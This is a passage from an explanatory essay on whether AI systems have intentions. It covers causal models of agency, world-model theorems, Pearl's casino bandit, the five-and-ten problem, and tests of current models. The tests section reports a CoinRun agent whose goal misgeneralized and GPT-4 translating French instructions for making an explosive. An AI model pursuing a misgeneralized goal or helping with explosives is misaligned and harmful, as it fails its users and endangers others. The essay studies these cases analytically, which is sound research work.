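| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right |

In the third row, the mouse does best by heading left in order to slip right. A mouse that switches in the second and third rows is responding to the consequences of its choice. It has to be aware of the changes, for instance from many trials on the new ice.

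Two more experiments show what the mouse is after. If we make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means to getting the cheese. If we instead make its choice have no effect on where it ends up, it also stops adapting to the location of the cheese. This confirms that it was adapting because of what its choice would lead to.

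By this criterion, the model-free garden robot is an agent while it is still learning, because it eventually responds to the cut pipe. It stops being one when its makers freeze its numbers. Kenton and colleagues accept this, saying that a trained policy is generally not an agent but that the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Even a thermostat counts as an agent when taken together with its designers, since they would have designed it differently if heaters cooled rooms. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

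A commenter on a summary of DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to call a system combined with its creation process an agent. It is even harder to attribute intentions to this combination, because a training run that ended last year isn't settled on doing anything now.

It may help to ask how a system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may evolve thicker fur over thousands of generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The model-free robot adapts by experience and the model-based one by planning. A language model with frozen weights can still adapt, unlike the frozen robot, because a user can teach it some things in the prompt. If we tell a coding agent that a command now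 deletes files instead of copying them, and it stops using the command, it has adapted without retraining.

The criterion's result also depends on which variables the researcher includes and on the model's level of detail. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. The level of detail matters in a common design where a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. Taken separately, the critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high predicted scores, so neither aims at the reward itself. The system as a whole does try to obtain the reward, and Kenton and colleagues recover this goal when they model the two parts as a single agent.

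### What adaptable agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently adaptable agent must contain a causal model to meet this definition, even though the definition concerns behaviour and doesn't appear to require one.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent whose utility depends on its decision and its environment. Someone intervenes on the environment, perhaps choosing at random between several interventions, and tells the agent which change they have made. The agent must then decide well without retraining. If it chooses optimally after every such change, we can use its choices to reconstruct the causal diagram and probabilities of all the environmental variables that influence its utility. The proof assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment,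 and the result can fail in rare, finely tuned cases. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, we can still recover an approximate model, although it may miss weak causal links.

A simple bet illustrates the idea of the proof. A neighbour bets every morning on whether the lawn is wet, and wins 1 if she is right. On dry nights, running the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability 0.8, which she knows and we don't. We tell her that we will run the sprinkler with probability *q*, and otherwise cover the lawn to keep it dry. The lawn will then be wet with probability 0.8*q*, so she should bet on "wet" only if *q* is above 0.625. We raise *q* until she changes her bet at 0.625, and then calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. By repeating this with other interventions, we can work out how the variables affect one another without asking her about them.

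Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what works. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It applies to the neighbour who bets on the lawn, but not to the robot that waters it. This limitation matters a great deal for intention, because intentions are mostly about bringing things about. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks in which the decision does affect the environment, because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs.

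### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models* for agents that do change their environment. By "world model" they mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action. The term has other meanings too, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them.

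The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. We can give it any goal that consists of up to *n* sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. Whatever the goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most:

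√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.8 and the agent always comes within 10% of the best chance of success, the error is at most 0.19 for goals with up to 11 sub-goals and 0.06 for goals with up to 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the sprinkler starts with probability 0.8 each time the robot presses the switch. We ask the robot either to move left and then get at most *k* starts in 20 presses, or to move right and then get more than *k*. The robot can't influence the number of starts, so it should pick the likelier option. It should move right for *k* up to 15 and left from 16 onwards. Dividing this switching point by the number of presses gives 16 / 20 = 0.8, the probability that a press starts the sprinkler.

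Richens and colleagues also tried this on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

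The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if we can learn nothing about any particular probability from its policy. To wet the grass now, the robot needs to know only that "on" is more likely to work than "off", whether the sprinkler works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. This fits the visitor with the green button, who needed very little knowledge to intend to water the lawn.

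### A model that the agent may not use

These theorems weaken the case that model-free agents can intend without a model, at least when the agents are versatile. "Model-free" describes how a system learns and selects actions, and such a system can still have learned a lot about what its actions do. If it can pursue enough goals that take many steps, its policy contains that information.

Whether the agent acts *because* of that information is another question. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model. They don't show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. An observer could recover the same model from a planner and from an enormous table of memorised responses. The difference between the two is crucial on Davidson's view of reasons, because a belief about consequences explains an action only if it helped cause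 that action.

The method also recovers how the environment actually works, but an agent's intentions depend on how it believes the environment works, as in the case of the man who accidentally ran over his uncle. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own model if they assume that it acts fairly consistently with one, but this already assumes that the agent has a model.

A world model isn't always a complete causal model either. Suppose the grass and the path always get wet at the same time. An agent could predict whether they will be wet after every action without knowing whether water runs from the grass to the path or the other way. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs this kind of knowledge to adapt to new environments, but not to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

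Both theorems concern the agent's environment. Neither implies that the agent represents its own intentions, which would take a self-model. They also don't show that a world model is enough for intention. A weather simulator may model storms very well without intending to cause one.

### Five measures of intentional action

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts use an approach without causal models in *The structure of intentional action*. They look for statistical traces of intention in an agent's actions and the events around it. They take five features from neuroscience and measure them with information theory, which counts in bits how much we can learn about one thing from another.

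*Conflict* is how uncertain the next action remains once we know the current events. A reflex has no conflict, and an even choice between two actions has one bit. *Control* is resistance to distractions. Suppose a commuter normally walks on with probability 0.8, but only 0.2 if she sees a banknote on the ground. If she sees one and walks on anyway, the measure is log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = −2, which counts as two bits of resistance.

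*Memory* is how much information past actions give about the next one. This is meant to separate plans from habits, which depend more on cues in the surroundings. *Endogeny* requires that no single event predicts the next action once we know the previous action. *Complexity* is the information about the next action that events give only in combination. For example, a robot might water when exactly one of two sensors reads "dry". If each sensor is equally likely to read "dry" or "wet", independently of the other, neither reading alone helps us predict what the robot will do, but the two together determine it.

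An intentional action should score well on the whole set, and intention becomes a matter of degree. Pandžić and colleagues expect the following results in simple tasks but haven't yet tested for them.

| Feature | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
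| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

On this view, a model-free agent has intentions to some extent and a model-based agent has them to a greater extent. The measures don't always support this attractive compromise. For example, no event predicts what a random agent will do next, so by the stated measure its endogeny should be high, not low.

The garden robot is a harder case. Its best policy is to water if and only if the night was dry. Once we know the weather, its action is certain, so its conflict is zero. The weather alone gives us all 0.88 bits of information about the sprinkler, so the robot fails on endogeny too. By these measures it looks like a reflex because its best policy is simple, even if it works out that policy each morning from a perfect causal model.

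The measures also don't identify what an agent intends. They might show that Bob, who burned down his garage, acted intentionally, but not whether he was after the insurance money or Alice's car. Pandžić and colleagues criticise Kenton's definition because its results depend on which variables the observer chooses. But their own measures require an observer to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, and they admit they have no general way of doing this.

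## What changes when an agent models its own intentions?

If we give the garden robot a self-model, with a variable *I* for its own intention, it can reason about why it is about to run the sprinkler and whether it should. It also faces a new difficulty, because predicting its own behaviour may change that behaviour.

### Pearl's blueprint

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models, thinks machines need a self-model to learn from their mistakes. In *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2012) cites Alan Turing's remark that a programmer who can trace the cause of a program's weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Pearl asks why a machine with a blueprint of itself couldn't trace the cause without the programmer.

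In "Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions", the last chapter of *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie suggest that a machine needs at least three things to get the benefits of agency: a causal model of the world, a causal model of its own software, and a memory of how its intents corresponded to events outside it. The model of the software can be superficial. A garden robot's might contain only a rain sensor, a planner and a battery check, with arrows showing which affects which. If the robot's memory shows that it watered the lawn in a downpour, it can use this simple model to investigate whether the sensor misread the weather or the planner failed to use the reading.

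A program can contain its own source code and prove things about it, so Pearl and Mackenzie go too far when they say that no machine can process a complete copy of its own software. But a program generally can't simulate itself in full and get the answer before it acts. For that purpose it needs a summary of itself, as they suggest.

Their best argument for representing intents is that it helps with communication. Suppose a football coach tells a player, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie." The coach can't list all the situations in which the advice applies, and doesn't know which processes in the player's brain led to the pass. But the player can use the intention he had at that moment as a label to find whatever process produced it, and give that process less weight next time, even though neither of them could describe it.

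This only helps if the player remembers his intention correctly. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that players often construct their reasons after the game, when the thousands of signals that competed for their attention are gone. A machine could avoid this by recording each intention as it forms. They also expect such a machine would sometimes have to answer "I wish I knew why", which would be more useful than an invented reason.

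An agent can also use its intention as evidence before it acts. In Pearl and Mackenzie's example, a former smoker who feels tempted to light a cigarette should ask what is behind the intention and whether doing the opposite would turn out better. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* lists "I am about to quit my job, but should I?" among the everyday questions that require causal reasoning. The words "I am about to" matter because people who are about to quit probably differ from people in general, and quitting may affect them differently.

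### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) presents a case in which an agent does badly unless it takes its own intentions into account. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. An unobserved confounder is a hidden factor that influences both the player's choice and the result.

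A casino has two machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. A sober gambler heads for M1 when the lights are off and for M2 when they are blinking, while a drunk gambler does the opposite. The gamblers don't know this about themselves, but the casino does, and its machines have sensors that detect drunkenness and adjust the odds.

| Gambler | Lights | About to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
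|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely, so a gambler who follows her first intention wins with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15.

The law requires a payout rate of at least 0.30, so the state sends inspectors, who pay gamblers to play a machine picked at random. On M1 these gamblers win with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and the probability on M2 is the same. The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum. Standard learning algorithms do no better than the inspectors, because they also compare the machines' average payouts and find no difference.

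Suppose someone stops a gambler who is about to play M1 and asks her to think again. She may not know whether she is drunk, and she doesn't know that the lights matter. But because she was about to play M1, she must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. In those two situations, M1 pays 0.15 on average and M2 pays (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. The same calculation for a gambler who was about to play M2 gives 0.15 for M2 and 0.45 for M1. If she goes against her first intention every time, she wins three times as often as she would by following it. She couldn't do better even if she knew everything in the table, because the machine she wasn't going to play is the better one in every row.

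She can work this out without seeing the table. Half of the gamblers whom the inspectors sent to M1 were going to play it anyway, and they won with probability 0.15. If *q* is the probability for the other half, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × *q*, so *q* is 0.45. This calculation needs both data from watching gamblers play freely and data from assigning them machines at random.

Ordinary bandit algorithms look for the action *a* that maximises E[*Y* | do(*a*)], the average payoff when someone sets the action from outside. Bareinboim and colleagues replace this with a different rule:

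choose the *a* that maximises E[*Y*ₐ | *I* = *x*]

*Y*ₐ is the payoff the agent would get by doing *a*, and *I* = *x* means that it was about to do *x*. The agent estimates how well each action would turn out for someone who, like itself, was about to do *x*. The same letter stands for the intention and the action because gamblers whom nobody interrupts do what they intend. The rule can also favour following the intention. For example, a doctor using it will follow her gut feeling about a drug if that feeling reflects something real about the patient that isn't in the notes.

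To use the rule with more than two options, an agent usually needs a new kind of experiment, in which it forms an intention, records it before acting, and then picks an action, sometimes at random. Over time it learns how each action turns out after each intention. This resembles Pearl and Mackenzie's suggestion that children have an "intention generator", which they sometimes defy for fun to see what happens.

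Bareinboim and colleagues simulated the casino 1,000 times, with 1,000 plays each time. A standard algorithm called Thompson sampling, which plays each machine in proportion to the estimated probability that it is the best, ended up about 150 wins short of the best possible strategy. A version that treated the intention as one more observation fell about 11 short. Their own version, which also started with data from gamblers who had followed their intentions, fell only about 1 short. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking the intention into account. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, by Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, later developed the method for combining data from observation, experiments and counterfactual reasoning.

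The result holds only if a hidden factor influences the agent's intentions. The garden robot's intention depends only on the weather, which the robot already observes, so the intention gives it no further information. A hidden factor is more plausible in a large neural network trained on human behaviour, since its output may depend on many features of a situation that neither people nor the network itself can list.

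### An intention that is not yet a choice

In the casino example, a gambler can form an intention, notice it and then not act on it, so the intention isn't yet a choice. She chooses between two open options, M1 and M2, only after someone interrupts her. Before that, she was heading to M1 because of drink and blinking lights, and she may never have considered M2.

The gambler seems to have been settled on M1, at least briefly, because she would have played it if nobody had stopped her. We can call this an intention without much commitment, though one could argue that it was only an inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues also call it a "predilection" and an "intuition", and a state that the agent reconsiders every time doesn't fit Bratman's idea of a commitment well. An agent that applied the rule to all its intentions would never keep a plan for long, so the rule is best suited to quick decisions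 that the agent faces repeatedly.

The rule is also consistent with Bratman's claim that an intention is not an extra reason to act. Her intention to play M1 is a symptom of the hidden facts that determine which machine is better, much as a rash is a symptom of measles. The intention itself doesn't count for or against M1.

She was about to play M1, so she changes her mind and decides on M2. But people who are about to play M2 do better on M1. If she applied the rule again, she would switch back, and she would never stop switching.

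The problem goes away because the data describe gamblers who had not done this calculation, and whose intentions therefore depended only on drink and lights. Her new intention also depends on the calculation, so it doesn't put her in the same group as people who headed for M2 spontaneously. Changing her mind has not changed how drunk she is, so her first intention is still the informative one, and she should act on what it implies.

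An agent with a self-model has to record *which* intention it is using as evidence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents deliberation as a process that can refine an intention through several stages, and takes the final intention as the agent's natural inclination. The experimenter interrupts the agent just before it acts on that intention. If a robot's designers later change how it deliberates, its old records may no longer apply, because the same intention would now have different causes.

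### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

The gambler uses a fact about what she was going to do, but treats what she will do now as open. Some philosophers think she has to treat it as open. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that someone who is deciding what to do can't also assign probabilities to her options. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an adequate theory of decision must not contain such probabilities. Neither denied that other people can predict what she will do, or that she can predict it herself when she isn't deliberating.

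One of their arguments is about betting. Many theorists measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth $1 more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $90 and pays $93 if she has coffee. She should buy it and have coffee, because the $3 gain is more than the $1 difference. If the ticket costs $1 and pays $1.50, she should refuse it and have tea. Taken at face value, the first response suggests that she thinks coffee is at least 97% likely, and the second that she thinks it is less than 67% likely. Her responses depend on how much she would gain and not on the odds, so they don't reveal any probability.

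They also argue that the probabilities would be useless. To compare two actions, she needs to know how well each would turn out if she did it, and it makes no difference how likely she is to do it. Causal models seem to support this. When the garden robot works out the effects of do(*S* = 1), it deletes the equation for the sprinkler, along with anything it implied about how likely the sprinkler was to run.

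Levi also worried about certainty. Suppose the woman is sure that she will choose rationally, and works out that tea is the rational choice. She can then be sure that she won't have coffee. But if an option isn't open to her when she is certain she won't take it, coffee was never open, and she has used the theory of rational choice to pick the only option she had.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Włodek Rabinowicz examined the first two arguments and concluded that an agent can predict what it will do while still deliberating about it. The betting argument is weaker than it looks, because offering the woman a ticket gives her new options. The offer may change how confident she is, so what she does with the ticket may tell us little about how confident she was beforehand.

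The American philosopher James Joyce accepts that predictions about one's own actions are peculiar. If a friend has ordered coffee every day for a year, we should expect her to order it today. But while she is deciding, her belief about what she will order doesn't have to be based on her record, because she can make it true by ordering. Joyce thinks this freedom explains what is special about deliberation, so we don't have to deny that she can assign probabilities to her own choices.

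The probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices can also be useful. In an old story that decision theorists have adapted, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he was predicted to choose. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time. If the man thinks he will go to Damascus with probability *p*, he should think that Death is there with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The more he leans towards Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa. He finds the two equally dangerous only when *p* is one half. He can't work out how good his options are without considering how likely he is to take them.

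Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He thinks that people often do have probabilities for what they will decide, and that the betting argument mainly shows what is wrong with defining probabilities by bets. Someone reading the menu at her usual restaurant can be fairly sure that she will order the usual and still be considering the fish. If she couldn't have a probability for her own order, she also couldn't have one for other events that depend on it, such as someone at her table ordering fish or the bill coming to more than $50.

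The replies seem right about probabilities between zero and one. A robot that shares a water tank with other robots needs an estimate of how much it will use tomorrow, even if it hasn't yet decided whether to water. Levi's worry about certainty is harder to dismiss, because an agent that is certain it won't do something can reach absurd conclusions about what would happen if it did.

### Five dollars or ten

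*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes an example of this in idealised AI agents, known as the five-and-ten problem. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It is given its own source code and the rule that it gets whichever bill it takes. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

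The program might not take the ten, though it seems obvious that it will. The difficulty comes from the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0", which we can call P.

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever the "if" part is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
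3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
4. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

If the program searches for long enough, it therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. It hasn't made a logical error. P is true, but only because the program takes the five, and the program takes the five because it has proved P.

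A designer could add a rule that if the program proves it won't take some option, it must take that option immediately. As long as its proofs are reliable, it can then never prove that it won't take the ten, which blocks the proof of P. The designer could also make the program occasionally pick at random, so that it is never certain what it will do. Both remedies keep the options open in roughly Levi's sense. They are also risky, because a robot may have good reason to be certain that it won't drive off a cliff, and both remedies rule out that certainty.

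A program that used interventions would not have the five-and-ten problem. To evaluate taking the ten, it would delete the part of the model that determines its action, set the action to "ten" and calculate that it gets $10. The calculation doesn't depend on what its code would really have done. The problem is therefore a good argument for keeping a self-model separate from the comparison of options.

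When an agent is part of the world it models, it isn't always clear what it should change in the model to imagine acting differently. For example, if someone has predicted a program's behaviour by running a copy of it, the program could imagine changing only its own action or the copy's action too. Demski and Garrabrant treat as unsolved the general question of how such an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

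### Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs

The American philosopher David Velleman gives self-prediction a central role in intention. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argues that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do, and that this belief brings about the action that makes it true.

Velleman starts with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know why he is walking there. The walker is likely to stop until he remembers. Velleman takes this to show that people want to know what they are doing and to make sense of it. This desire gives them a motive to do what they expect themselves to do. If someone comes to believe that he will go home at six, going home will make sense to him and staying will be puzzling, so the belief makes him more likely to go.

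We can build a crude version of this into the garden robot. The robot first forecasts whether it will run the sprinkler, then loses 3 points if it does something else. As before, it gets 10 points for wet grass and loses 2 for running the sprinkler. After a rainy night the grass is wet anyway, but the robot still does whatever it forecast. If it forecast "on", it gets 10 − 2 = 8 points by running the sprinkler and 10 − 3 = 7 by leaving it off. If it forecast "off", it gets 10 by leaving the sprinkler off and 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 by running it.

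After a dry night, the forecast "on" still comes true. But if the robot forecasts "off", leaving the sprinkler off gives it 0 and running it gives it 8 − 3 = 5, so it runs the sprinkler and the forecast is false. So the robot can't make itself do just anything by expecting to do it. Velleman accepts similar limits for people, who can expect only what their other motives allow. Within those limits, he thinks they are free to believe any of several incompatible things about their next action, because whichever they believe will come true.

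This explains how an agent can treat its action as open while also predicting it. It also reconnects intention and choice, since making up one's mind is the same as adopting the belief. The gambler in the casino is different because she notices her intention and then asks whether to act on it.

Paul Grice had already objected that theories of this kind seem to allow wishful thinking. We normally need evidence before we believe something, and wanting it to be true is not evidence. Velleman answers that the agent has evidence as soon as it forms the belief, because it knows that such beliefs tend to come true. The robot's case shows that this answer is incomplete. After rain, the evidence would support "on" just as well as "off" once the robot had adopted it, but "on" wastes water. Something other than evidence, such as a comparison of 10 with 8, has to determine which forecast the robot adopts.

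To have intentions in Velleman's sense, a machine must represent its future action, and the representation must help cause the action. The machine must also have a general drive to act in ways it expects and understands, and it must represent its belief about what it will do as helping to cause the action through that drive. A program that logs its behaviour and predicts tomorrow's from today's meets only the first condition. The robot with the 3-point penalty meets the second and has a rough substitute for the drive, but it does not represent its forecasts as affecting what it does.

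### Knowing without looking

Anscombe thought that people usually know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. In her example, a shopper and the detective following him both have a list of what the shopper buys, but only the detective has to watch him to write it. Someone who had to look at her hand to find out that she was writing a letter would not be writing it intentionally.

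In one of her more extreme examples, Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see, purely by giving orders and without getting any reports. If the builders follow his orders, he knows what they are building, because it depends on what he has in mind. If they ignore him, he is wrong about what is happening, but that doesn't make his orders mistaken. Anscombe calls the man's knowledge in the first case practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, describes it as the cause of what it understands.

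A machine with this kind of knowledge would have to report what it is doing from the same state that guides its actions. We could test the garden robot by switching off its cameras and corrupting its logs. If it still correctly reports that it is going to the tap to fetch water for the tomatoes, it isn't relying on observation. We could then change the entry in its list of intentions, which should change both its report and its route. If only the route changes, the report comes from somewhere else, such as a guess about what robots of its kind usually do.

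A follower of Anscombe might not be satisfied, because she denied that an intention is an inner state that causes the action. The test would also be too easy for some programs, since any machine that prints the command it is executing would pass. Such a program has no answer to "Why?" that connects the command to an end, as the man at the pump could connect his pumping to the water supply. Testing whether language models recognise their own intentions is harder, because nobody knows in advance where in the network the guiding state is.

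### Intending with doubts

Velleman identifies an intention to do something with a belief that one will do it. Bratman's main objection is that people can have the intention without the belief, as Bratman's forgetful cyclist does.

An example from Davidson also creates difficulties for Anscombe. A man presses hard on a form because he wants to make ten carbon copies, but he doubts that the tenth will be legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing at the time that he was making them. Velleman could reply that the man is only settled on trying, and that we should distinguish an aim from an intention. Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that a man who really intends to make ten copies will check the last one and press harder if it is too faint, so he is in the process of making ten copies even if the first attempt fails. This reply works well for tasks that allow a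 second attempt, but not when the man has only one form.

The objection also applies to machines. Suppose the garden robot's hose is so old that it delivers water only 30% of the time. The robot puts "water the tomatoes" on its list, rejects conflicting requests and drives to the tap, while its self-model gives it a 30% chance of success. The robot is working properly, because its list records what it has settled on doing, not how likely it is to succeed. If it used a single variable for both, it would have to either drop the plan or overestimate its chance of success.

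Bratman also points out that people can be wrong about what they intend. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon may believe that she intends to renew her passport when she has never settled on doing it. Her beliefs are consistent, but her plan is missing a step. A robot's self-model can contain the same error if it includes an intention to refill the tank that isn't on the robot's actual list of intentions. The robot can discover the mistake only if the intention and its representation are separate and it has a record, like the one Pearl and Mackenzie propose, of what it was actually about to do.

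## What do tests of present AI systems show?

Most trained systems don't keep a list of intentions like the garden robot's, so researchers need other evidence of what these systems intend. They can change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes, alter a system's internal activity, ask it what it meant to do, or read the reasoning it writes down. These methods provide evidence about different senses of "intention", and some of the results are easy to overinterpret.

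### The coin that an agent ignored

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at getting there. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

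Counting how often the agent got the coin would hardly have revealed this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with randomly placed coins, apparently because it ran into many of them on its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

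More varied training changes what an agent does. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and it then collected coins wherever they were.

In the original levels, both agents run right and finish with the coin, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition by checking whether each agent changes its policy when it is guaranteed the coin. Putting the coin directly in front of an agent comes close to guaranteeing it. The first agent still runs to the end of the level, so it wasn't running there to get the coin. The second agent takes the coin instead of running to the end, so it did intend to get it.

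This is good evidence about the intention with which each agent acts, but it is incomplete. A full test would also guarantee combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible. They conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent to run to the end of the level. Moving the coin also can't show whether that agent intends to reach the end or just has a habit of moving right.

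### An ambulance, a banana and a translation

A language model's circumstances are mostly text, so a researcher can try to guarantee an outcome by writing that it has already happened. Ward and colleagues did this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one test, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is on the way, GPT-4 tells him to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic. Its advice changes once help is guaranteed, so by the behavioural definition it gave the first answer in order to get him to seek help.

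In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana" once. The user asked what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting. When he suggested an apple, it agreed and then went back to hinting. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 doesn't stop hinting whenever the user names a fruit. The ambulance test has no such control. It would be more convincing if we knew that an irrelevant addition, such as the colour of the user's sofa, left the first answer unchanged.

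GPT-4 also seemed to pursue a means to a goal. Ward and colleagues gave it the goal of getting a user to say "banana", told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" as soon as he had. This matches the example of the robot that intends to get the beans because it wants to make coffee. The test doesn't show whether a goal given in the prompt is GPT-4's own.

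In one test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the definition leads to the doubtful conclusion that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him how to make the explosive, since it refused once his knowledge was guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, it resembles the man who unknowingly ran over his uncle, and it didn't intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the explicit mention of the explosive made it care more about avoiding harm than about being helpful. In that case, it may have taught the user intentionally.

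On both accounts, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Unlike an intervention in a causal model, a sentence in a prompt can also reveal a fact, signal danger or change the goal. This seems to be the most serious problem with testing language models this way, and running more conversations would not solve it.

Ward and colleagues report only a few conversations with one model, which newer models replaced long ago. They also had to assume that a reply with a different meaning reflects a different policy. Their results show how such a test works and where it can mislead, but they are weak evidence about what any current model intends.

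### Ability and effort

An agent can have a goal but not use its full abilities to pursue it, and a yes-or-no test of intention will miss this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that separates what a model is able to do from how fully it uses those abilities. Suppose separate tests show that a travel-booking program can find the cheapest flight 90% of the time and can fill in the booking form correctly 90% of the time. If it used both abilities fully, and its mistakes were independent, it would book the cheapest flight in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. If it does so in only 60%, it isn't fully using its abilities.

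The researchers tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This isn't necessarily a fault, because many ethical principles require an agent to refrain from some ways of achieving its goals, and an agent that used every ability it had to pursue every goal would be dangerous.

The shortfall could also have a cause other than lack of effort. Combining two abilities may require a third, such as keeping track of a long task, that the separate tests didn't measure. The measure also uses goals that a researcher gives the model, so it shows how fully the model takes up those goals but not what it would pursue without them.

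*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a sceptical position, as its title suggests. Dennett could accept the claim in the title and still hold that the goals are real, while followers of Davidson will want to examine the system's internal workings.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, while it wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers had guessed that the model would write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

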